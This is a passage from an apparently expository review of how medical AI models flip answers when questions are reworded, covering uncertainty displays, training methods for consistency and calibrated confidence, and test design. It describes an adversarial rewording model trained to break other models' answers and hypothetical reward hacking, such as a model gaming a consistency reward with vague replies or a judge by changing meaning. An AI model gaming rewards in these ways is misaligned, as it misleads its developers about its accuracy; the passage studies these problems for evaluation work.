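More detailed warnings are not always better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US adults who had degrees but did not work in medicine eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

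Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was about six points whether the AI was right or wrong. Perhaps the unshaded words looked more trustworthy by comparison. The diagram didn't change agreement, but participants who saw it checked less. They clicked a link on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for participants shown no uncertainty, and searched the web less. None of the displays improved accuracy, and both the diagram and the single score made people less confident in their own answers.

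The researchers suggest that this may be because models' uncertainty scores are often overconfident. They deliberately didn't select answers for the quality of their scores, so better scores might have helped. The three displays also differed in design and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail alone was responsible. Still, the drop in checking is a warning to designers that a detailed account of an AI's doubts can make people feel that someone has already checked the answer.

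### Evidence from clinicians

Trials with clinicians provide less evidence on this point. A 2026 review, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, found only one experiment that directly measured clinicians' trust, in remote consultations about strep throat. Clinicians trusted two AI displays slightly less than a familiar scoring rule. But the AI's recommendations were always correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether clinicians would catch an error.

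Using a language model can considerably raise confidence in a diagnosis. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 randomised trial, students' average confidence in their diagnosis rose from 5.2 to 7 after they used a model. Much of the increase was justified, since 91% of them listed the right diagnosis among their top five, compared with 47% of the control group. The reported results don't show how students respond when a model's answer includes a statement of uncertainty.

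Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee GPs in Germany about how they use language models. The trainees most often checked answers against guidelines and other established sources. One said that noticing an error takes some knowledge of the subject, and three acknowledged that a model's output had at some point risked swaying them strongly. Several used a model for reassurance when no senior colleague was available. Telling trainees like these that an answer is unstable should include the exact finding to check, because they may not know which part of a fluent answer is weak.

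### Objections to reporting doubt

People ignore warnings to some extent. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people accepted 48% of the wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but", compared with 67% in the group that saw no hedges. People without the AI gave the wrong answer to those questions only 35% of the time. A hedge is therefore too weak a safeguard when an error would be serious, and the system should withhold the answer. A report that includes the competing answer might be harder to ignore than a vague warning, but none of these reader experiments tested one.

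Telling patients that an answer is uncertain might also frighten them. The experiments described above can't settle this, because participants were answering test questions and had no symptoms of their own to worry about. But first-person hedges did reduce trust, lowering people's willingness to use the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. Some patients might turn to a chatbot that sounds more certain. When an AI tells a patient that its answer is unstable, it can at least make clear that the doubt is about the answer and isn't a sign that the patient is ill. It can also give the patient something definite to do.

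Constant hedging carries no information. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it hedges all 100, a hedged answer is right 80% of the time, the same as the model's overall accuracy. If it hedges only 20 answers, and 12 of those are wrong, hedged answers are right 40% of the time and the others 90%, so the hedge helps the reader see which answers are less reliable. This is a reason to hedge selectively, but a system needs a good check to do that.

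### One X-ray, four replies

In the earlier X-ray example, the model answered yes to all ten questions about "fluid around the lung" and to only two of ten about a "pleural effusion". Suppose again that answers with this split have been right 60% of the time and that the patient is stable. The patient has a copy of the X-ray and asks whether there is fluid around the lung. A bare answer would be:

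> Yes, there is fluid around the lung.

This leaves out the eight "no" answers, all of them to questions about a "pleural effusion". A stock disclaimer adds very little:

> Yes, there is fluid around the lung. AI can make mistakes, so please consult a healthcare professional.

The second sentence is true of every reply the system gives, so it doesn't mark this one as doubtful. It also leaves out what the professional should look at and how soon. A useful report for the patient might read:

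> I can't tell from this X-ray whether there is fluid around your lung. My answer changed when I reworded the question. This is a problem with my answer and doesn't show whether your lung is healthy. I recommend asking the clinic that ordered the X-ray for the radiologist's report in the next day or two. If you become short of breath or have chest pain, you need emergency help straight away.

This version leaves out the counts, the medical term and the fact that most of the answers were yes. The patient needs the radiologist's report whichever answer is right, and mentioning such an unreliable majority could cause needless worry. The system can still give the details if the patient asks.

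A clinician can make more use of the details:

> It is not settled whether there is a pleural effusion. The answer was yes in 10 of 10 runs that asked about "fluid around the lung" and in 2 of 10 that asked about a "pleural effusion". The difference follows the wording and may not reflect anything on the image. Answers with a similar split have been right about 60% of the time. I suggest a radiologist's reading or an ultrasound. If the patient becomes breathless, action should not wait for either.

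This report still can't show why the model treats the two terms differently or which part of the image led to a yes. It gives the counts for each term but leaves out the total of 12 to 8. A clinician might take that total as mild support for an effusion, but it depends on which wordings the system tried.

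## Training models to handle rewording

The checks described so far work around the model's sensitivity to wording without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to give the same answer across wordings, or to respond well when its answer is in doubt. In the second case, the model learns to state its confidence honestly, withhold the answer or ask for a missing fact.

### Adding rewordings to the training data

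The simplest way to make answers agree is to show the model the same case in different words, with the same right answer each time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetiJev*, did this with small models for eye care, which choose from a list of answers instead of writing text. For questions about grading a disease, they built the training data in five steps:

1. A program makes up a set of findings, such as the number of haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, and computes the right grade from published rules.
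2. A language model writes the findings up as a clinical note without stating the grade.
3. The language model writes another note in different words, for example by spelling out numbers or describing the left eye first.
4. In a separate call, the language model extracts the findings from each note. The researchers keep a note only if every finding matches the original.
5. The eye-care model trains on both notes, with the same grade as the right answer.

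The fourth step checks the clinical content item by item, so it is stricter than asking a model whether two texts mean the same thing. It works only when developers know the full list of findings in advance.

In a pilot on three grading systems, the researchers trained one copy of their smallest model on standard notes only and another on the same notes plus one reworded note per case. The table shows how often each copy answered correctly.

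| Test notes | Trained on standard notes | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Reworded by the model that wrote the training notes | 83.0% | 99.5% |
| Reworded by a different model | 78.1% | 97.4% |

The first copy had learned the grading rules almost perfectly, but only for one style of writing. On reworded notes it did worse than a much larger general model that had no training on the task and scored 84.7% and 83.3%. Every flip involves at least one wrong answer, so the second copy's scores mean it can flip between standard notes and the other model's rewordings on at most about 3% of questions.

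The researchers reworded the patient notes but kept the questions in fixed templates, so their results are only indirect evidence about reworded questions. Grading by published rules suits the method unusually well, because a program can compute the right answer. Language models wrote every note, and real patients and clinicians probably vary their wording more.

### Penalising disagreement

A developer can also train a model directly on whether its answers agree. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this with MedGemma-4B, the chest X-ray model from their PSF-Med study. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains added ones, in this case about 0.1% of the total. They trained the model on 500 pairs of yes-or-no questions with known answers.

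For each pair, the model gives a probability of yes to both wordings. The training program then computes a penalty, or loss, and adjusts the added weights to reduce it:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(p\,\|\,p') + D(p'\,\|\,p)\big] - \ln p(y) - \ln p'(y)$$

Here p and p′ are the model's probabilities for the two wordings, and y is the right answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The part in brackets penalises disagreement, and the rest penalises low confidence in the right answer. In this example the right answer is yes:

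| Probability of yes for each wording | Disagreement | Error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The second row scores as well as the third on disagreement alone, although the model is confidently wrong both times. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained a model on only the disagreement part, it learned to answer yes to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

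With both parts, the model flipped on 7 of 158 questions (4.4%), down from 23 (14.6%). It got 130 right, down from 133, a difference that could easily be chance. On 250 questions about Spanish X-rays, which the training had not included, the flip rate by question fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. Half the right answers in each set were yes, so a model that always gave the same answer would have scored 50%.

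Liu and colleagues added a similar penalty to RetiJev's training on clinical decisions. The penalty compares the model's current prediction with a running average of its earlier predictions for other versions of the same patient description. Accuracy on new diagnosis questions rose from 65.9% to 68.9%, only five more right answers out of 164. Accuracy on grading questions also rose slightly, even though the penalty did not apply to them, so some of these small gains may be noise. The comparison covered only accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't show how many flips the penalty prevented.

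### A low flip rate and a worse model

In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan compare two trained versions of MedGemma-4B, one with added weights in five of the model's 34 layers and one with added weights in all 34. The table gives accuracy, followed by the share of question–rewording pairs in which the answer flipped.

| Version | US X-rays | Spanish X-rays | Vietnamese X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3% / 6.7% | 59.0% / 13.1% | 57.2% / 12.7% |
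| Five layers | 89.9% / 4.2% | 82.1% / 7.5% | 74.7% / 8.5% |
| All layers | 84.3% / 3.3% | 40.0% / 10.3% | 53.5% / 5.8% |

The all-layer version had the lowest flip rate on the US X-rays, but it answered only 40.0% of the Spanish questions correctly, far below the original model. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the all-layer version memorised patterns in the text of the questions.

The Vietnamese results show more clearly the risk of a hospital choosing a version by its flip rate, because the all-layer version was both the most consistent and the least accurate. If rewording leaves accuracy unchanged, its answers were right about 54% of the time when two wordings agreed, compared with 77% for the five-layer version.

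The five-layer version's gain on the Spanish X-rays, from 59.0% to 82.1%, may also be partly misleading. Training the same five layers raised accuracy by only 3 points on the Spanish set in which half the answers were "yes". If most of the findings in the larger set were absent, a model could gain a lot there just by answering "no" more often.

### Rewarding agreement within a group

Free-text answers have no single probability of yes to compare. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) introduces a method for them called Con-RAG, for systems that look up documents before answering. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each round has four steps:

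1. The model answers six rewordings of a question four times each.
2. A program scores each answer by its average similarity to answers to the other rewordings. To save time, it compares each answer with only three others.
3. If the right answer is known, the program adds a reward for accuracy.
4. Training makes an answer more likely if it scored above the average for its own wording, and less likely if it scored below.

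The earlier X-ray example shows what the agreement reward does. In that example, the model says yes in one of five answers to each "pleural effusion" wording and in all five answers to each "fluid around the lung" wording. Suppose matching answers have a similarity of 1 and opposite answers have a similarity of 0. The next table gives the rewards for an answer to "Is there a pleural effusion?"

| Answer | Agreement only | With 1 point for accuracy, if there is no effusion |
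|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| No | 0.27 | 1.27 |

Rewarding agreement alone pushes the answer towards yes, whether or not the patient has an effusion. Adding the accuracy reward pushes it towards no, which is right in this case. But the two questions about "fluid around the lung" provide no training signal, because all five answers to each are yes and so none scores above the average for its wording. The model would keep answering yes to that term and no to the other. The method therefore works best on wordings that already produce mixed answers, and may do little for a model that gives each wording its own fixed answer.

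Con-RAG did well on general-knowledge questions. With both rewards, agreement between Llama-3.1-8B's answers to different rewordings of TriviaQA questions rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, as judged by another model. Exact-match accuracy rose from 56% to 77%. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, shows what each reward contributed:

| Reward | Exact-match accuracy | Agreement across rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
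| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

For questions that need long answers, the researchers used no reference answers and added a small penalty for drifting from the original model, because otherwise a model might earn the reward by giving the same vague reply to everything. Agreement rose from 62.8% to 72.7% on one set and from 53.2% to 59.3% on another. Judged accuracy rose by 4 points on the first set and fell by 2 points on the second.

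A medical version of Con-RAG would need a different measure of similarity between answers. Con-RAG counts shared words and short phrases, which is fast but ignores most of the meaning. "Go to hospital now" shares four words with "Do not go to hospital now" and none with "Seek emergency care immediately", so training on that score would favour the contradictory answer over the equivalent one. The researchers also tried a score based on meaning, which gave similar results but took more computing. A clinical developer could instead compare the actions the answers recommend.

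### Damping one internal feature

Intervening in a model while it runs can also reduce flips. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal state into thousands of features, most of them zero at any moment. One feature in MedGemma-4B, number 3818, was strong for formal questions and weak for casual ones, with an activation of 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?"

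Setting this feature to zero for every question cut the flip rate on US X-rays by 31%, from 15.6% to 10.8%, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Zeroing another feature of similar strength had almost no effect. The model also relied slightly more on the image. When the X-ray was replaced with a blank image, the model gave the same answer 63.1% of the time, down from 66.4%, so it didn't become more consistent by ignoring the image.

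What the feature represents is less clear. PSF-Med classes questions of the form "Does this show X?" as casual and reports that they barely activate the feature. But in their LoRA paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured an activation of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and zero for requests to exclude a pneumothorax. They conclude that the feature distinguishes questions about presence from questions about absence.

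If so, zeroing it could stop the model from distinguishing questions that need opposite answers, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" PSF-Med leaves such pairs out of its main test, so the 31% cut doesn't show whether the model still tells them apart. A developer should test this before using the method.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before giving it to the model. This lowered the flip rate only to 12.4%. At temperature 0, identical questions should get identical answers, so the rewriting program must often have failed to match two wordings of the same finding. Using both methods together lowered the rate to 9.2%, with accuracy 2.1 points below the original.

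### Rewarding honest confidence

None of these methods will stop every answer from changing when a question is reworded, so the second aim is still needed. Training on accuracy alone works against that aim. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the model is not penalized for guessing or for sounding certain.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence with each answer and changed the reward to

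$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The table works it out for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
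| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The honest figure earns the most. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward simplifies to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term disappears only when the stated confidence equals p, leaving p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. A model therefore can't gain by choosing a worse answer because its confidence in that answer is easier to state accurately.

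This isn't true of every reward for honesty. A common alternative is the logarithmic score, which is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If a right answer earns an additional 1, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, earns −0.07 on average. An answer that the model knows is wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. Training could then teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

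Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several documents, after removing some of the documents. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 with training on accuracy alone, while accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six sets of unfamiliar questions, the gap was 40 points before this training. Training on accuracy alone raised it to 46, and RLCR lowered it to 21, which is still poor calibration.

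The RLCR models also gave high confidence to contradictory answers less often, though the test produced those answers by repeating the same wording. If the same holds for reworded questions, it would help with flips, since the worst case for a user is a confident yes to one wording and a confident no to another.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the logarithmic score without letting the model get a higher reward for a worse answer. The model answers first, and training rewards only the confidence it then states. The score penalizes overconfidence severely. When the chance of being right is 60%, stating 60% confidence scores −0.67 on average, stating 90% scores −0.98 and stating 99% scores −1.85. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on trivia and report that its better calibration carried over to new tasks, in tests that included medical exam questions.

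### Confidence about medical images

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, adapted this kind of training to medical images. They prepared four versions of each multiple-choice question by combining either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or different ones. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became its target confidence. For example, if removing the image lowered the model's accuracy from 80% to 30%, its stated confidence should also fall by 50 points. A further penalty kept the model's answers close to those of the original model.

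After training, the gap between MedGemma-4B's confidence and its accuracy, averaged over three test sets, fell from 41.6 to 15.5 points. The average AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.549 to 0.693, but it varied widely between sets. It was 0.926 on the set that supplied the training questions, 0.640 on a second and 0.514 on the hardest, which is close to guessing. On the hardest set, the model expressed less confidence after training, but its confidence gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong.

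None of these three methods rewords the questions, so the confidence they teach could hide disagreement between wordings. Suppose the patient in the earlier X-ray example does have an effusion. Training on each wording separately would teach the model to state 100% confidence when asked about "fluid around the lung" and 20% when asked about a "pleural effusion". Both figures match its accuracy on that wording, but a user who asks about fluid would not learn that the model usually gets the other wording wrong. Setting the target to the share of right answers across all the wordings would give 60% for both. This would be a small change to Senoglu and colleagues' method, though it needs testing.

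### Training to withhold

Rewards can also train a model to withhold doubtful answers. As with Chow's rule, the rewards set the threshold. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a withheld one and −3 for a wrong one, answering has a higher expected reward than withholding only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. But this training builds the threshold into the model, so a hospital that wanted a threshold of 95% for patients and 80% for radiologists would need two versions. If the model is trained to state its confidence instead, a separate program can set the threshold for each group.

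Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe an older approach, in which developers estimate the model's confidence in each training answer and replace the doubtful answers with refusals. Any errors in those estimates carry over to the trained model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* that a model trained on refusals may learn to refuse in familiar situations without learning to judge its own reasoning.

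Researchers trained models to compare reasoning. Several models solved 8,556 maths problems, and a stronger model judged which of two solutions was more trustworthy, or whether both were good or both bad. It judged each pair eight times, and the researchers kept the pair if at least five of the judgements agreed. The model being trained learned to reproduce these comparisons before its ordinary maths training.

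On AbstentionBench, the set of unanswerable questions described earlier, the comparisons raised the abstention score of a 14-billion-parameter model by 5.6 points over ordinary training. This score combines how many unanswerable questions a model refuses with how often its refusals are justified. Maths accuracy also rose by 2.2 points. The abstention score rose less for a 32-billion-parameter model, which refused only 51.6% of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.7%.

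The study only partly supports the finding that reasoning training makes models less willing to withhold answers. When a prompt told the 14-billion-parameter model to abstain when necessary, ordinary maths training reduced the share of unanswerable questions it refused from 59.5% to 49.9%. Without that prompt, the share rose from 38.7% to 45.2%. A developer who relies on a prompt to make a model withhold answers should therefore test the prompt again after any further training.

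### Training to ask

To ask a useful question, a model must first detect that a fact is missing and identify which one. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) trains models to do both. Its ConfiDx models are four open models fine-tuned on about 17,000 hospital notes, each labelled with the diagnostic criteria it met and whether the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis.

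Before this training, the models scored at most 5.7% on recognising uncertain diagnoses. Afterwards they scored 59% to 66%, and averaged 47% on diseases absent from the training data and 50% on notes from another institution. They scored only 21% to 25% on explaining the uncertainty. ConfiDx can therefore often recognise that a note is insufficient without correctly identifying why, so a system built on it might ask for the wrong fact.

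The models may still be useful to clinicians. Experts who used ConfiDx did 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty and 26% better at explaining it than experts working alone.

A reward for asking questions would have to favour those whose replies could change the answer. It could give 1 point for a right final answer and deduct 0.05 for each question. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time about ibuprofen in pregnancy, and always right once it knows how many weeks pregnant the woman is. Answering at once earns 0.60 on average, and asking how many weeks first earns 0.95. Asking instead whether this is her first pregnancy earns 0.55, because the reply doesn't help. Given Yang and Wu's results, rewarding firm diagnoses instead of right ones would be riskier.

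### Whether training for agreement hides errors

Training a model to give the same answer when a question is reworded could reduce disagreement between its answers faster than it reduces errors. Disagreement would then be a weaker warning sign. This concern is inferred from published totals and needs to be tested directly.

The totals come from Sadanandan and Behzadan's 158 questions. If the two wordings are equally accurate, each is wrong on half of the flips, which gives these estimates:

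| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 23 | 7 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 28 |
| Wrong answers on questions that flip (estimate) | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answers with no flip (estimate) | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| Accuracy where the wordings agree (estimate) | 90% | 84% |

Before training, a system that withheld every answer that flipped when the question was reworded would have caught nearly half of the errors. After training, the same system would catch about an eighth. It would answer 16 more questions, but 11 of those answers would be wrong.

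The training did little harm to a chatbot that answers without checking other wordings, and users who phrase the same question differently are more likely to get the same answer. It mainly harms systems that use disagreement between answers to decide when to hedge or withhold. Developers also need to measure again how often agreeing answers are right, because retraining the model makes any earlier figure out of date.

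The warning matters less if training also makes the answers right. In the RetiJev pilot, accuracy on reworded notes rose to 99.5%, which left few errors to catch. A model's confidence may also still help identify errors when disagreement no longer does. Liu and colleagues trained their smallest model with the agreement penalty and ranked its answers to new clinical questions by confidence. The least confident 20% of answers contained 51% of the errors.

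If the same language model writes the rewordings for both training and the later check, the check will mostly use the kinds of wording that the clinical model has already learned to answer consistently. An answer could then pass the check but still change when patients use their own words. Using a different model to write the rewordings for the check, and including some questions written by real patients, would reduce that risk.

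If the training adds separate weights, as LoRA does, a developer can also switch them off to recover the original model. The system could then answer with the trained model and check whether the original model's answer changes when the question is reworded. This would require more computing, and the developer would first have to test whether those changes predict the trained model's errors.

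## Testing how a model behaves when its answer is unstable

A flip rate measures how often a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, but not what the user is told when that happens. Two systems can have the same flip rate even if one presents whichever answer it generated and the other reports that it can't settle the question. To tell them apart, a developer has to find the questions on which each model is unstable and read its complete replies to them.

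### The steps of a test

1. Collect questions like those the system will receive, and have clinicians confirm the right answers.
2. Write several rewordings of each question and discard any that change its meaning.
3. Put every wording to the model several times, and label each question as stable or unstable for that model.
4. Send the complete system one ordinary message per question, in a wording not used in the third step.
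5. Sort the replies into answered, hedged, asked and withheld, and compare them with the labels.

Published questions can have faulty answer keys. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 3,076 medical questions, and none matched the answer key on 107 of them. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the keys and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It may share the other models' mistakes, so a clinician should make the final decision about each key. Without a check of the keys, the test would record some right answers as stable errors.

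Models mostly flip on different questions, so a developer can't reuse another model's list of unstable questions. The third step should use more wordings than the system tries before it replies. If both use the same four wordings, the test can't catch a flip that the system missed. The test also needs stable questions, because otherwise a system that withheld every answer would get a perfect score.

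A measure of inconsistency must also include the answer to the original wording. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) includes a maths question for which Qwen3-8B chose option D in the original wording and option B, the correct answer, in all seven altered versions. The inconsistency score was zero because it compares only the answers to the altered versions, but anyone who typed the original question would have got the wrong answer.

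### Which replies are failures

In the next table, "right" and "wrong" describe the model's answer to the user's own wording. If the system withheld that answer, the tester takes it from the system's log.

| Model's answer | Answered plainly | Hedged | Asked for a fact | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | Success | Minor failure: needless doubt | Minor failure, unless the fact could change the advice | Failure: needless refusal |
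| Stable and wrong | Failure that rewording can't reveal | Partial success if the reader checks | Success if the reply corrects the error | Success |
| Unstable and right | Failure: right by luck | Success | Success if the missing fact caused the flip | Acceptable |
| Unstable and wrong | Failure, and the main target of the test | Partial success, but a failure if the error is dangerous | Success if the missing fact caused the flip | Success |

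The "right by luck" cell counts as a failure here because the next user may phrase the question differently and get the opposite answer. This choice is debatable, since the user in that cell came to no harm. A developer who wants to estimate actual harm can leave the cell out.

In an emergency, such as a possible brain haemorrhage, a model fails in every row of the table if it withholds advice or asks a question that delays the advice to go to hospital. The labels should depend on the recommended action, so different diagnoses that lead to the same correct advice count as stable and right.

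A reply should count as hedged only if it identifies what is in doubt. If a stock disclaimer were enough, a system could have every reply scored as hedged by adding the same sentence to all of them.

### Replies that common tests leave out

Sadanandan and Behzadan used a program to classify each reply to PSF-Med's chest X-ray questions as yes or no. They excluded the replies that it couldn't classify, which made up 3.2% of MedGemma-4B's replies and 8.7% of RadFM's. Hedges such as "possibly" were the main reason for exclusion for two of the six models listed, and refusals were the main reason for a third. The other reasons were long explanations, off-topic replies and unclear wording. The researchers also excluded conditional replies such as "If you're asking about X, then yes", although such a reply may be the best response to an ambiguous question.

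Suppose a model changes its answers to 10 of 100 questions when they are rephrased, and its developer trains it to reply "cannot determine" to those ten. If a test excludes such replies, the model will score zero changed answers on the remaining 90. A model that refused ten easy questions and answered the other 90 consistently would get the same score, so the score doesn't show whether a model has learned when to withhold an answer.

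The exclusions could also change the flip rate considerably. A pair is dropped if either of its replies is unclear, so excluding 3.2% of replies could remove up to 6.4% of pairs. MedGemma-4B flipped on 6.7% of the US pairs that remained. If 6.4% of the US pairs were excluded and every one of them went from a clear answer to a hedge, the answer would have changed in nearly 13% of all US pairs.

In their study of training with LoRA, Sadanandan and Behzadan told MedGemma to respond with only yes or no and compared the probabilities of those two words. This is a sensible way to study what causes flips, but because it prevents hedging, it can't show whether the model would have expressed doubt.

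Multiple-choice tests have a similar limit, and MedAbstain and CLEAR showed that adding an option to decline changes models' behaviour. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to practice by giving models seven versions of each exam question. One was the original, and five changed the answer options, for example by removing their letters or replacing the right option with "None of the provided options". The last removed the options and asked for a free-text answer. They counted how many questions a model answered correctly in all seven versions, and how many it answered consistently, whether or not it was right.

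Even the free-text version penalises doubt, because Cocchieri and colleagues count an answer that matches two of the original options as both wrong and inconsistent. A doctor who replied "pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, and a scan would tell them apart" would fail, although that could be the best answer to an incomplete case.

Formatting can also make an answer seem to change when it hasn't. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, noticed that their early tests marked some right answers wrong because of how the models had written them. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Their revised grading program accepts an option's letter, its text or both. A test of rewording should also allow for differences in format, and a person should check a sample of the program's grading decisions.

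### Counting flips

As the MedGemma-4B figures showed, flip rates are higher when counted per question than per pair. If each of four rewordings has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, one tester could report 5% per pair and another 18.5% per question for the same model. A third method compares every wording, including the original, with every other. The next table applies all three methods to one question with an original wording and four rewordings.

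| Which answers differ | By question | By original–rewording pair | By all pairs of wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewording differs from the rest | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Two rewordings differ from the rest | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| The original differs from all four rewordings | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The first and last rows both have one odd answer out of five, but the pair rate is four times as high when the odd answer is to the original question. On 500 PSF-Med questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that comparing all wordings ranked the models in the same order as their own measure did. The choice of measure may therefore matter little for ranking models, but it matters a great deal when setting a maximum acceptable rate.

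A model can also have a low flip rate because it always gives the same answer. On the PSF-Med leaderboard of August 2026, the University of New Haven's SAIL Lab lists a flip rate of 0.8% for MedGemma-1.5-4B on the Vietnamese X-rays. The lab leaves this figure out of the model's average because the model answered yes to more than 98% of the original questions on those X-rays. Reporting the share of yes answers beside the flip rate makes such cases easy to spot.

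Results from different versions of a test aren't comparable. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 22.8% of pairs from the 500 hardest US questions in the PSF-Med paper, but on only 5.2% in the leaderboard's version of that test. The leaderboard's margins of error are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the roughly 6,200 pairs per model were separate observations. The pairs come from 1,500 questions, and several share the same original answer. Claude Opus 5 flipped on 8.4% of pairs with its thinking mode off and 9.5% with it on, a difference that could be due to chance.

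### Accuracy on the worst wording

A stricter measure gives credit for a question only if the model answers every wording of it correctly. This suits a hospital, which can't control how patients phrase their questions. But the score falls as the tester adds wordings, and it also depends on who writes them.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write rewordings that break other models' answers. They used reinforcement learning in two stages:

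1. The model earns a reward for rewordings that keep the meaning, and more if they differ from its other attempts. DeepSeek-V3 judges the meaning, and a changed meaning earns nothing.
2. A second model answers the reworded question. The rewriting model now earns a reward only if that answer is wrong, with up to two extra points for a serious error.

Yu and colleagues trained it on simple factual questions, using Qwen2.5-3B to answer them, and then tried its rewordings on other models. For each model, they used only questions it had answered correctly, and the table shows how many it got wrong after rewording.

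| Model | Wrong on a single rewording | Wrong on at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 did worse than Llama on a single rewording but better on the worst of five, so the ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5 failed at least once on 26.0% of questions, compared with the 40.7% expected if its failures were independent. This suggests that its failures cluster on certain questions, which is useful for a system designed to identify those questions and hedge.

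These rates don't predict how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer, because the rewriting model was used to find wordings that cause errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the worst of five rewordings turned 73.7% of Llama's right answers into wrong ones before the rewriting model had any training and 87.0% afterwards, though Llama itself hadn't changed. The test also counts only right answers that become wrong, so it misses any errors that a rewording would have corrected.

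A search for damaging rewordings will also find the judge's mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether rewordings kept the original meaning during both training and testing, so the rewriting model could earn a reward by changing the meaning in a way that DeepSeek-V3 failed to detect. One bad rewording is enough to fail a question, so if 2% of rewordings had an undetected change in meaning, almost 10% of questions would have at least one such rewording among five. In medicine, a clinician should therefore review every rewording that appears to break an answer. The method could then find dangerous failures, while ordinary rewordings would give a fairer estimate of how often rewording changes an answer.

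Yu and colleagues also used the rewordings as training data for Qwen3-8B. They tested it on up to eight rewordings of each factual question and counted its right answers in three ways:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all rewordings answered correctly | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| Questions right on every rewording | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Questions right on at least one rewording | 38.3% | 35.4% |

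The training made Qwen much more consistent on questions it could already sometimes answer, but slightly reduced the number it could answer at all. A tester who reported only the last row would conclude that the training failed.

### When every answer has to be right

The strongest general models also score lower when a test requires consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in families of four closely related tasks. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4%.

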